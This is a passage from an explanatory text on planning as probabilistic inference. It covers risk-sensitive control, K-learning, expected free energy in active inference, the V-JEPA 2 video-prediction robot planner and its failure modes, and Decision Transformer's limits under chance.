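$$\frac1\lambda\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda R}\big]$$

where $R$ is the total reward. The same quantity is the highest value of expected reward under the planner's beliefs, minus $1/\lambda$ times the KL divergence of those beliefs from the true odds. When $\lambda$ is 1, believing in a certain win costs only 2.3. The gamble then seems to be worth 7.7, and the planner takes it. When $\lambda$ is 0.1, the same belief costs 23. The preference switches to the safe action once $\lambda$ falls below about 0.44, and as $\lambda$ approaches zero the beliefs have to match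 the true odds and the planner maximizes ordinary expected reward. So the remedy for optimism has two parts, the right entropy and a small $\lambda$.

Another popular calculation, called marginal MAP, averages over what might happen but chooses a fixed sequence of actions. Suppose a player can take a reward of 7 and leave, or stay, watch a coin land and earn 10 for naming the side that came up. Staying earns 10 every time, but a fixed plan has to name a side before the coin lands, so it earns only 5 on average. A planner using marginal MAP therefore takes the 7. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues built a test in which a planner could accept a penalty to reduce its need to react to events. Their method never accepted the penalty and earned a reward of 1, while a method based on marginal MAP accepted it and earned 0.33.

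In a world without chance there is nothing to react to, so marginal MAP and searching for the single most probable path both give the same answer as exact planning. This explains why such methods often worked.

Treating planning as inference is useful in practice because approximate inference methods can then be adapted for planning. A network of 30 computers, each either up or down, has more than a billion states, too many for a backward pass through all of them. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues adapted a standard inference algorithm into *value belief propagation*, which passes messages only between parts that affect each other, although it may fail to converge. On 5,000 small random problems, it beat even exact versions of the other types of inference when outcomes were highly random. When there was little randomness, the exact versions of the two MAP methods beat it. On six sets of tasks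 from a 2011 planning competition, it roughly matched the best existing method on the four nearly deterministic sets and clearly beat the marginal MAP method on the two noisier ones.

### Not knowing the odds

Holding the world's probabilities fixed assumes that the planner knows them. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, show what can happen when it doesn't. An agent chooses repeatedly among $N$ actions. One of them always pays 1. Another always pays 2 or always pays −2, with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know which. The rest pay 0.999. Trying the unknown action once reveals what it always pays, and is worth doing if there are more than three rounds.

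Soft Q-learning, the learning algorithm that follows from Levine's scheme, weights each action by $\exp(\beta \times \text{average reward})$, where a higher $\beta$ makes the choice less random. The unknown action's average reward is zero. With 100 actions, the agent tries it about once in 270 rounds when $\beta$ is 1, and about once in two million when $\beta$ is 10. In the dual control example, the backwards engine sat idle because the controller likewise used an average in place of an unknown fact.

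O'Donoghue and colleagues measure *regret*, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the answer from the start. The best strategy tries the unknown action at once. Half the time it earns −2 when it could have earned 1, so its average regret is 1.5. Thompson sampling, an old method, draws one of the possible worlds at random, according to its current probability, and acts as if it were real. Its regret is 2. The regret of soft Q-learning grows with the number of actions, even at its best setting.

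Their remedy, *K-learning*, averages after taking the exponential instead of before, but only over what the agent doesn't know. The unknown action's weight becomes the average of $e^{2\beta}$ and $e^{-2\beta}$. With 100 actions and a $\beta$ of 10, the agent now tries it 99 percent of the time, and regret stays at or below 2.2. The same averaging led to the gamble, where the gambler can't learn anything from one dice roll about the next. It helps here because the agent can find out whether its optimism was justified and use the answer in every later round.

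The difference matters more when a reward lies many steps away. In another test, the agent crosses a grid of $N$ by $N$ cells and finds the reward only if it moves right at every step, with a small penalty each time. Random moves succeed once in $2^N$ attempts, or about once in a million on a 20-by-20 grid. Thompson sampling and K-learning worked on large grids, but soft Q-learning did not. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms from the basic scheme do very well where exploration isn't the main difficulty.

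### Expected free energy

Active inference deals with the need to explore by writing it into the quantity that a plan should minimize. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, define the expected free energy of a plan as

$$G=\text{risk}+\text{ambiguity}-\text{novelty}$$

The goal term, *risk*, is the KL divergence of the states the plan is expected to produce from a distribution of preferred states. It differs slightly from expected reward. Suppose a tenant's preferences assign probability 0.9 to a warm room and 0.1 to a cold one. A plan that always keeps the room warm has a risk of 0.11, while one that leaves it cold a tenth of the time matches the preferences exactly and has a risk of zero.

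The other two terms concern information. *Ambiguity* is the average uncertainty about observations when the state is known. It is 0.69 for a sensor no better than a coin toss and zero for a perfect one, so a plan scores better if it leads to states where the sensors work well. *Novelty* is how much the agent expects to learn about fixed facts it doesn't know. If a rock is equally likely to be valuable or worthless, a test that is right 90 percent of the time has a novelty of 0.37.

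Supporters of active inference have presented this formula as a consequence of minimizing free energy, the quantity that both perception and reflexes minimize in the theory of the moving arm. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley disputed the derivation in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2021). They argued that the natural way to extend free energy into the future discourages exploration, so the drive to gather information must have another source.

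Nuijten and colleagues prove in reply that minimizing ordinary free energy yields the formula, plus a penalty for changing beliefs, if the agent's model contains extra "epistemic priors". One of these makes a plan more probable if it could lead to a wide range of states. Another favours states with predictable observations, and the last favours observations that would change the agent's mind about the unknown facts. The proof puts planning in the same mathematical form as perception. But they chose the priors to produce the information terms, and the priors depend on the beliefs that the inference is meant to calculate. Millidge and colleagues' main point therefore still holds, because the priors already contain the preference for information.

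### Two corrections and three grid worlds

A later paper from the same group replaces the epistemic priors with explicit entropies. In June 2026, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, showed that full planning with expected free energy takes two corrections to plain inference. With $u$ for actions, $x$ for states, $y$ for observations and $\theta$ for the unknown facts, the agent minimizes its ordinary free energy plus

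$$\underbrace{\sum_t H(u_t\mid x_{t-1})}_{\text{planning}}+\underbrace{\sum_t\Big[2H(y_t\mid x_t,\theta)-H(x_t\mid x_{t-1},u_t)-H(y_t\mid x_t)\Big]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The planning correction, from Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, cancels the bonus for random actions. In the epistemic correction, the entropy of the next state changes the goal term from expected reward to risk, and the observation entropies add terms for ambiguity and novelty. Nuijten and colleagues credit the planning correction with penalizing plans that rely on luck, but the gamble shows that it does so only if something else keeps the agent's beliefs in line with the true odds.

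The formula is recent and may change again. Nuijten and Lukashchuk (2025), in *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*, had described active inference with a shorter formula that lacked the planning correction and the novelty term. They also found that the computation grows with the square of the number of states, which limits the method to small environments unless the states can be broken into groups.

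Nuijten and colleagues tested the corrections in three small grid worlds, with 1,000 episodes for each method. In Frozen Lake, the agent must avoid holes that it senses poorly from a distance, and it can use a step to turn on a scanner that stays on. RockSample has three rocks that may be good or bad. The agent can check a rock from a distance, collect it, or leave for a fixed reward. In Wumpus World, breezes and smells are signs of hidden dangers nearby, and a scan makes these signs clearer for one step.

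| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inference | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Planning correction only | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Planning correction and next-state entropy | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Group's earlier heuristic, without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Both corrections in full | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The earlier heuristic did well in Frozen Lake because the scanner permanently reduces ambiguity. In RockSample, a check has no lasting effect on the sensors and is useful only for what it reveals about one rock. Only the full method ever checked a rock, and it collected 98.7 percent of the good ones, while all the other methods went straight to the exit.

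These results show that the planning correction isn't enough by itself, but not whether the epistemic correction needs it, because no run used the epistemic correction alone. The comparison in RockSample also favors expected free energy more than it appears to, because all the planners tested keep their beliefs about the rocks fixed while they plan. Nuijten and colleagues say that a check has no value without the novelty term, since collecting an unchecked rock loses reward on average, but this is true only for such planners. Suppose good and bad rocks are equally likely, and collecting a good one adds 10 to the reward while collecting a bad one subtracts 12. Collecting blindly loses 1 on average, but using a reliable check and collecting only good rocks earns 5. A dual controller, which plans for what it will learn, would check the rock to earn that higher reward, even without a novelty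 term. Its calculation is far too slow in large problems. The novelty term is a faster substitute, but the experiments don't show how closely it approximates the full calculation.

### Does active inference contain optimal control?

van de Laar, Özçelikkale and Wymeersch (2021), in *Application of the Free Energy Principle to Estimation and Control*, say that it does, at least for linear-quadratic-Gaussian problems like the boat. They turn the control cost into a prior belief about the future, as in the elbow example, so that the agent expects to find itself in cheap states. Under certain conditions, minimizing free energy then gives the same estimates and actions as the classical solution. They present the classical problem as a special case of active inference.

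Imohiosen, Watson and Peters (2020), in *Active Inference or Control as Inference?*, reverse this containment. They present active inference as control as inference for a system that the agent observes only in part, when the cost depends on the observations. They treat a target as a sensor reading that hasn't arrived yet. For the boat, the list of readings would contain the real ones so far, followed by a zero for each minute to come. The real readings have the sensor's error variance, while the zeros have a variance that shrinks the more the divers mind being off target. A single calculation over the whole list estimates where the boat has been and infers what the engine should do next. Their worked example reproduces the classical regulator when there is little noise, and the helpful current that the boat's autopilot inferred suggests why the noise has to be small.

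The two claims are compatible, because both papers take active inference to mean minimizing free energy with goals as prior beliefs, and neither includes a reward for novelty. On that definition, the theories overlap so much that either can describe the other's standard problems. The novelty term sets them apart. Suppose the rock is in a locked case, so that the agent can check it but never collect it. A dual controller would accept no loss to check it, since no later choice depends on the result, but an agent that minimizes expected free energy would accept a loss of up to 0.37 on its other terms.

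## A video-prediction model that controls a robot arm by search

The planners in the last section started with a known world model, or at least a short list of possible ones. Nobody can write down such a model for a robot arm picking up a cup from a cluttered table, so researchers train one on recordings. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, learned mostly from internet video and then controlled arms in two laboratories that do not appear in its training data. It is an example of what the opening section called construction, in which engineers turn a predictor into a controller by adding a goal and a search.

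### Predicting a summary of the video

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained the system in two stages. The first stage used over a million hours of video with no record of actions. An encoder network divides each video into patches and summarizes each patch as a list of numbers. Training hides some patches, and a second network, the predictor, learns to predict their numbers from the remaining patches.

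A model that predicted pixels would be penalized for every blade of grass it misplaced. A summary can leave out such details and keep the path of a moving object. But when the model predicts summaries, the encoder could make the predictor's job trivial by giving every video the same numbers. Like the brain in active inference, the system could remove its error by changing the thing predicted instead of the prediction. To prevent this, Assran and colleagues compute the target summaries with a slowly changing copy of the encoder, which training does not adjust to suit the predictor.

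The resulting model forecasts well. With a small classifier added, it was given kitchen videos that stopped one second before an action began, and it produced five guesses about what would come next. Averaged across the kinds of action, the right one was among the five 39.7 percent of the time, compared with 27.6 percent for the best earlier system. But this kind of forecast can't control anything, because the model has no input for actions. If a hand reaches for a tap, the model may predict running water, because people who reach for taps usually turn them on, but a planner can't use it to predict what would happen if the hand did something else.

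### Adding the effect of actions

The second stage adds actions as an input. Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned"), on less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a collection of recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. That is about one hour for every 16,000 hours of video in the first stage. The recordings include failed attempts, and the training used no labels for the task or for success. Each action is seven numbers that give the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening over a quarter of a second. The new predictor uses the video so far and the next action to forecast the encoder's summary of the next frame.

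In the heated house, past records misled the controller because the owner used full heat only on freezing nights. The arm's records are probably less misleading, since each action is a measured movement of the gripper and the camera shows much of what the operator was reacting to. But the model gets no information about the camera's position, so it has to infer from the picture which way an action will move the gripper, and the robot's base is often out of view. Assran and colleagues tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well. The boat whose engine might have been backwards had a similar problem, which a small trial move could solve.

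### From a goal image to a movement

To use the predictor as a controller, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The encoder turns it into a summary $z_{goal}$. If $z$ is the summary of the current frame and $s$ the state of the gripper, the planner scores an action $a$ by

$$E(a)=\big\|\,P(a;\,s,z)-z_{goal}\,\big\|_1$$

where $P$ is the predicted summary and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. Lower is better.

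The planner searches for an action with a low score using the *cross-entropy method*. It draws 800 actions from a bell curve, predicts the result of each, keeps those that come nearest the goal, and fits a new bell curve to them. Suppose the photograph shows the gripper 5 centimetres further left. The first batch of actions goes in all directions, but the best ones may move the gripper 2 to 8 centimetres to the left, and the planner draws the next batch from a curve fitted to those. After ten rounds, the arm carries out the action at the centre of the last curve. The camera then takes a new picture and the search begins again. Each movement requires 8,000 predictions, which took 16 seconds on one graphics card.

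Looking again after every movement makes up for rough forecasts. In one test the correct move was 10 centimetres, but the move with the lowest score was about 5 centimetres. A robot that covers half the distance and then looks again can still reach its target. In the reaching tests, the gripper came within 4 centimetres of its target.

Prediction and steering are about as cleanly separated here as in any working machine, because the goal, the measure of distance and the optimiser all come from outside the predictor. If the goal photograph showed the cup lying on its side, the system would use the same network with the same parameters to knock it over.

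The measure of distance, the least obvious of these additions, counts every difference between two summaries, including those nobody cares about. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) points out that the usual safeguards against identical summaries do not make the distances between summaries meaningful. In its experiments, the summaries did not clearly separate tipped cups from upright ones, and planning for a goal forty steps away failed in 38 to 52 percent of trials with the cup.

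Reducing the distance can also move the gripper the wrong way. To move a cup from the left of a table to the right, the gripper first has to go left, away from its position in the final photograph. A planner that looks one action ahead is unlikely to choose that move. For picking and placing, Assran and colleagues therefore did part of the steering themselves, by supplying two more photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and switching from one photograph to the next after a fixed number of steps.

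### Results on real arms

Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2-AC with two other systems. Octo is a policy trained to copy demonstrations, first on over a million of them and then on all of Droid. It takes a goal image and produces actions without a search. Cosmos is a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video. They also fine-tuned it on Droid and used it with the same kind of search as V-JEPA 2-AC.

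| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo | Cosmos (second lab only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% |
| Carry a cup | 75% | 15% | not tested |
| Carry a box | 75% | 70% | not tested |
| Pick and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| Pick and place a box | 65% | 10% | 0% |

The first two columns are averages over ten trials in each of two laboratories, so the 25 percent for grasping a box is five successes in twenty. The model's advantage over Octo with the cup is too large to be due to chance, but the two performed almost equally at carrying a box.

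The comparison with Cosmos confounds forecast quality with the amount of search. Cosmos used a tenth as many samples as V-JEPA 2-AC and still needed 4 minutes per action, so an 18-action pick-and-place attempt took over an hour, compared with about five minutes for V-JEPA 2-AC. Assran and colleagues say V-JEPA 2-AC did better at every skill, but in the laboratory that tested both, both models grasped the box in 20 percent of trials.

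### Dreamer and MuZero

Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2020, does its planning during training. Its world model predicts rewards as well as the next summary of the scene. Starting from a remembered situation, the model predicts the results of a policy's actions over a few steps, and training adjusts the policy to earn more predicted reward. On the real task, the policy then produces each action directly. This makes acting fast, but it ties the policy to the reward it was trained on, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC needs only a new photograph for a new goal. A policy can also come to rely on mistakes in the model. Dreamer limits this by collecting new experience with the current policy, which corrects the model in the situations the policy leads to. *Physical AI* (2026) describes DayDreamer, a version that applies the method to physical robots.

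MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, searches as V-JEPA 2-AC does but learns a different kind of model. It reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi without a built-in copy of the rules. One network turns the board into a summary, another predicts the next summary and any reward after a move, and a third estimates the final result and which moves look promising. The networks are trained to match the rewards and results of real games and the moves the search preferred. They are not trained to reproduce the board from the summary, so in a video game where clouds drift past without affecting the score, the summary can leave the clouds out. What the model learns to predict therefore depends on the goal, whereas the summaries made by Meta's encoder were fixed before anyone chose a goal. A model trained MuZero's way may be of little use for a different goal.

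### When the search finds the model's mistakes

A search over forecasts tends to pick actions whose forecasts are too favourable. Suppose a planner considers unfamiliar plans that would all leave the gripper 10 centimetres from its goal, and its forecasts of that distance have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. On average, the best-looking of 100 such plans will seem to end 5 centimetres from the goal, and the best-looking of 10,000 will seem to end 2.3 centimetres from it.

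Suppose the planner also considers one familiar plan, which the model correctly predicts will end 4 centimetres from the goal. Against 100 unfamiliar plans, the familiar plan has the best forecast 87 percent of the time. Against 10,000, it almost never does, so the longer search leaves the gripper 10 centimetres from the goal instead of 4. The gambler who conditioned on success assumed the dice would be lucky, and holding the dice's odds at their true values corrected that mistake. The same fix doesn't help here, because the planner relies on its own estimates of the odds, and its search favours plans for which those estimates are too optimistic.

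Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect by pausing the search after every round and carrying out its current plan in a simulator. In one task, an agent had to go through a door in a wall to reach another room. The plans solved 56 percent of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60, although the predicted distance to the goal kept falling over the first 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues compare the failed plans to images that an optimiser has altered to fool a classifier, such as a mosaic of coloured blocks that the classifier confidently labels as a cat.

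They traced most of these failures to a fault in the training records. For each unit of action, the agent moved two units in the pictures but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both, so it underestimated by half how far an action would change the position, and the search chose actions that were too large. The fault had not shown up in the model's average error on test data.

The problem is common in such planners but not universal. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and search method. In seven, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier round had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 percent. They did not test V-JEPA 2-AC, whose short horizon and limits on movement give its search fewer opportunities to go wrong.

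A failed plan can also mean that the search was too short. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, distinguish search failures from scoring failures by having the planner score a known solution. In a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block, the known solution scored better than every recorded candidate in 17 of 20 failures, so the search had missed a plan with a better score. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot tasks, the known solution never scored better.

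The problem on Metaworld was the model's predictions, not the distance measure. The measure ranked a success above a failure 94 percent of the time when applied to images of real outcomes, but only 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance, when applied to predicted ones. For each task, Jia and colleagues then took the 30 short stretches of recorded demonstrations that matched it best, averaged their actions and carried out the averaged actions without using the model. This solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while using the model to choose among the demonstrations solved at most 87.

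Ordinary accuracy tests miss the problem because, like the scoring rules discussed earlier, they cover only the forecasts that somebody checks. A recording contains one action for each moment and doesn't show what other actions would have done. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) found that trained models often match the recorded outcome better when given a slightly wrong action than when given the real one. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) adds that the search concentrates on errors that are rare in the data and so hardly affect the average error.

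### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to keep the search close to what the model has seen. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner considers only movements of up to about 13 centimetres, because larger ones are unusual in the recordings. *Back on Track* (2026) draws its candidates from near an existing policy's actions. According to the paper, this reduces the exploitation of errors but does not eliminate it. Limits on single actions cannot rule out a plan that combines ordinary actions into a sequence the model gets wrong. Such limits slightly lowered success in two of Tian and colleagues' three main tasks.

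Another approach is to train several predictors and penalise plans on which they disagree. Tian and colleagues propose a cheaper check that needs only one. A small extra network looks at two successive predicted states and infers the action that would lead from one to the other. If the inferred actions differ from the planned ones, the plan is inconsistent with its own forecast and incurs a penalty. Their models predict one state for every five actions, and many sets of five actions have the same result, so the check compares only the sums. The results for the wall task, each from a single plan without a second look, were:

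| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full search | 39% |
| Actions limited to the range in the training data | 52% |
| Search stopped early | 56% |
| Penalty for disagreement among five predictors | 61% |
| Consistency check | 76% |
| Model fine-tuned on corrected records | 82% |

The check gave no significant benefit where the search had been doing little harm, and in one such case the success rate fell from 67 to 52 percent. The check also illustrates a point from Zhu's (2026) *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. Predicting the result of an action, inferring the action from its result, and choosing an action can all be read as conditional probabilities from one joint distribution over actions and observations. This is another case of shared mathematics, although a policy derived from recordings this way will pursue the same goals as the people recorded.

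Looking again and replanning often corrects the problem. When the planner on the wall task used shorter searches and could replan after seeing the result of its first plan, it solved 88 percent of the problems without the check and 89 percent with it. Feedback helps less when the goal is far beyond the planner's horizon. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that forecast five steps ahead succeeded in 23 percent of episodes without looking again and in 30 percent when it replanned after every step. A planner that forecast thirty steps ahead without looking again succeeded in 36 percent.

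### Whether better predictors steer better

Researchers can also try to remove the errors by training larger predictors on more data. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained successors to V-JEPA 2-AC with up to 8 billion parameters, compared with 300 million in the original. Their data include 6,692 hours of recordings with actions from twelve kinds of robot, over a hundred times as many hours as the original used. The encoder comes from *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026). Prediction error fell smoothly as training used more computing power, and a curve fitted to the smaller models closely predicted the error of the largest.

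On simple reaching tasks in a simulated kitchen, models that predicted better also controlled the arm better. The link was weak when an appliance blocked the direct path, and a model with 300 million parameters did better than one with a billion. Zholus and colleagues had trained these models to chain only two forecasts, but the planner needed longer chains. After they trained the models on chains of ten, larger models again tended to do better. Prediction error was a good guide to how well a model controlled the arm only once training covered the kind of forecast the planner used.

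The form of the prediction also affects how often the robot succeeds. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which organises its predictions around objects, reports 86.1 percent success on a set of robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2 percent for planning with V-JEPA 2.1. For placing an object, it reports 76.7 percent success, compared with zero for V-JEPA 2.1.

On a real arm, the largest RoboJEPA model needed only a photograph of the final goal, while V-JEPA 2-AC also needed photographs of intermediate steps. RoboJEPA grasped objects in 67 percent of trials, lifted them in 50 percent, and picked and placed them in 27 percent. Planning several steps ahead took a few seconds on several graphics processors. Zholus and colleagues also tested $\pi_{0.5}$, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements without searching over forecasts. It succeeded in 5 percent of trials at grasping, 0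 percent at lifting, and 53 percent at picking and placing.

They treat this only as a rough comparison, because the two systems were trained differently and received their goals in different forms. They suspect that $\pi_{0.5}$ failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in Droid's instructions. Giving the goal as a photograph of a raised object avoids that problem. But on pick and place, the hardest of the three tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded about twice as often as the system that searches.

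## Decision Transformer: acting by predicting what goes with a high score

V-JEPA 2-AC predicts what each movement would do and then searches for a good one. Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, learns from recordings to predict which action a player took, given the situation and the score the player went on to earn. It has no search and no separate world model. To use it as a controller, someone enters a high score, and the machine carries out whatever action the model predicts. This works when scores depend mainly on actions, and goes wrong when they depend on luck or on information the recorded players had but the model doesn't receive.

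### Rewards as commands

*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed taking a reward as input and producing an action, whereas conventional reinforcement learning takes an action as input and predicts the reward. The input is a command, such as an instruction to earn 3 points within 20 seconds.

A learner that has never obeyed a command can still get training examples by labeling its past behavior with commands that the behavior would have satisfied. If a robot bumped around a room for 20 seconds and earned 3 points, its movements are a correct response to the command to earn 3 points in 20 seconds. Every pair of start and end times in a run gives another example, so a run of 1,000 steps yields about half a million. After training on these, the robot is told to earn more points than it ever has, and its attempt is added to the training data.

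The network should predict probabilities for the possible actions, not an average action. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an agent can pass an obstacle on the left or the right. If both work equally often, the average of the successful actions is to go straight ahead, into the obstacle.

### From recorded walks to a route

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the idea with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which predicts the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones. They write each recorded run as a repeating series of three items: the score still to come, the state and the action. One of their examples is finding the shortest path to a goal, where every step has a reward of −1. Suppose two people wander at random and leave these records:

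| Walk | Score still to come | Place | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −3 | A | go to C |
| First | −2 | C | go to B |
| First | −1 | B | go to the goal |
| Second | −3 | C | go to A |
| Second | −2 | A | go to B |
| Second | −1 | B | go to the goal |

The score still to come is the sum of all later rewards, so we can fill in that column only after a walk has ended. During training, we give the model the sequence up to some point and adjust the model to assign more probability to the action that followed.

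If we put an agent at A and ask for a score of −2, the model predicts a move to B, because the walker at A with −2 still to come went there. The agent takes that step and earns −1, which leaves −1 of the target. At B with −1 still to come, the recorded action leads to the goal, so the agent gets there in two steps, although the person who set out from A took three. If we had asked for −3, the agent would have taken the longer route through C. If we had asked for −1 at A, no record would match, and the model's prediction would depend on how the network generalizes.

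Chen and colleagues tried this with 1,000 random walks among 20 places. They also had the model predict the remaining score and weighted those predictions towards high scores, so they did not have to supply the length of the shortest path. The model's routes were nearly as short as possible, and 15.8 percent of them did not appear in any recorded walk.

### The original results

The main tests were in *offline reinforcement learning*, where a system learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything out. The strongest conventional method in the comparison was Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which estimates the score that will follow each action. It uses the estimates for later steps to update those for earlier ones, and keeps them low to avoid overrating unfamiliar actions.

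| Test | Decision Transformer | CQL | Copying all recorded runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Simulated walking robots, average | 74.7 | 63.9 | 46.4 |
| Key-to-Door, 1,000 random runs | 71.8% | 13.1% | 1.4% |

A score of 100 matches a professional player on the four Atari games and an expert policy on the robot tasks. Decision Transformer's lead on Breakout is uncertain because its results varied widely across three training runs.

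Decision Transformer had its clearest advantage in Key-to-Door, where an agent must pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room, and reach a door in a third. The agent earns a reward only if it reaches the door with the key. CQL has to pass the value of the key back through all the steps between the door and the key, while Decision Transformer has the final score as an input at every step. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues withheld all reward from a hopping robot until the end of a run, CQL's score on one set of recordings fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while Decision Transformer's stayed at about 107.

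Chen and colleagues also tested a simpler explanation, that the model just imitates the best runs. Copying only the top 10 percent of the data did as well as Decision Transformer on eight sets of robot recordings, averaging 56.7 against 56.1. On Pong, where recordings were scarce, the same method scored 2.5, so Decision Transformer must have learned something useful from the poorer runs in that game. They suggest that Decision Transformer also succeeds because it does not search for the action with the highest estimated value, and so does not exploit errors in the estimates as the robot planners did.

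### When high scores come from luck

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a model learns from unlimited data. If $\beta(a\mid s)$ is how often the recorded players chose action $a$ in state $s$, and $g$ is the score they went on to earn, the model's policy is

$$P(a\mid s,g)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{P(g\mid s)}$$

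So the policy starts from the players' habits and favours the actions that preceded the target score unusually often.

They prove that this policy is close to optimal under three conditions. Each action must nearly always have the same result, with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of anything else. At least a share $\alpha$ of the recorded runs from each starting point must earn exactly the target score. And the target must fall by the reward received at each step. With $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the average score then falls short of the target by at most

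$$\epsilon\left(\frac1\alpha+2\right)H^2$$

If a run has ten steps, one action in a thousand has a surprising result, and a tenth of the recorded runs reached the target, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of 10. If only one run in a hundred reached the target, the bound rises to 10.2, which is more than the maximum score and so is no guarantee. In a world without chance, $\epsilon$ is zero, and asking for the best achievable score gives optimal behaviour as long as that score occurs anywhere in the records.

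Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that the method can fail when outcomes depend on chance. In their simplest game, one action always scores 1 and the other two are gambles. One of the gambles scores 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The recorded player chose at random, so among the runs that scored exactly 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third gambled. A model that is asked for a score of 1 copies this mixture and averages −0.17. This is the same optimistic inference that Levine's planner had to correct. More recordings do not help, because the mixture stays the same.

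Choosing a better target doesn't always help either. In a medical version of an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a good treatment cures 90 percent of patients and a bad one cures 10 percent, but doctors gave the good one to only 10 patients in 100, so nine patients recovered on each treatment. A model given recovery as its target picks the two treatments equally often, and half its patients are cured. With failure as the target, it does much worse. Comparing the cure rates would have identified the good treatment.

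Paster and colleagues tested the problem in three games where the best possible average score is 1. In their version of Connect Four, the opponent has a 20 percent chance of failing to play in the rightmost column, and the recordings include a player who always plays there. In 2048, players slide and merge numbered tiles, and new tiles arrive at random.

| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Paster and colleagues' fix |
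|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for Decision Transformer is doubtful. The paper's results table gives 0.80, but its discussion puts the model's average at most at 0.2, which is a 60 percent win rate. If the lower figure is right, Decision Transformer did worse than CQL as well. In the game 2048, Decision Transformer performed the same whether it was trained on 5 percent of the data or all 5 million steps.

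Their fix, called ESPER, replaces the score of each run with the average score of similar runs. One network sorts the runs into groups, while another tries to predict each next state from the past and the group. Training penalizes any grouping that makes those predictions easier. It would penalize a group of winning gambles, because membership reveals how the gamble turned out, but not a group of all the runs that took the same gamble. Putting every run into a single group would avoid the penalty too, so the groups must also help to predict the players' actions. Each gamble that averages −2.5 is now labeled −2.5, even if it won, so a request for a score of 1 leads to the sure payment.

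ESPER needs a fairly good model of how states follow one another, and Paster and colleagues warn that its training is sensitive to settings. Schmidhuber had already suggested commanding expected rewards instead of actual ones. He noted that if chance also affects the next state, estimating expected rewards requires *dynamic programming*, which works back from later steps to earlier ones, as the boat's regulator did. Both remedies bring back some of the methods that predicting actions was supposed to replace.

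### When nobody recorded a good run

Even when a game involves no chance, good runs may be too rare to learn from. In a game like one that Brandfonbrener and colleagues analyse, a player goes through a left or a right door and then presses buttons on a panel up to 20 times, but a wrong press ends the game. Behind the left door, each correct press earns 1 point, and the recorded players pressed correctly 10 percent of the time. Behind the right door, each correct press earns half a point, and they pressed correctly 50 percent of the time.

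Someone who knows the correct buttons should choose the left door, where they can earn 20 points instead of 10. But games that earned 3 points are far more common behind the right door, so a model asked for 3 points goes right about 90 percent of the time. It also prefers the right door for every other target above zero and up to 10. A target above 10 would make it choose the left door, but only about one recorded game in 200 billion would score that high. Dynamic programming needs far fewer games because it can combine examples of single presses.

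Combining parts of different runs is called *trajectory stitching*. Suppose all the recorded commuters who start at home walk to the station and board the wrong train, while others start at the station and board the right one. Dynamic programming would combine the walk from home with the right train. But no run from home ended well, so a model that conditions on success from home has no successful example to copy. Decision Transformer's memory can make this worse, because everyone with a history of "home, then station" took the wrong train.

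Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a similar task with a point moving around a walled area. A simple network that used only the current position did almost as well as dynamic programming, while Decision Transformer failed. When they added a third set of runs that led away from the goal, the simple network failed too. Some stitching can occur, as the new routes in the shortest-path experiment show, but the random walks in that experiment had crossed the same places in many orders.

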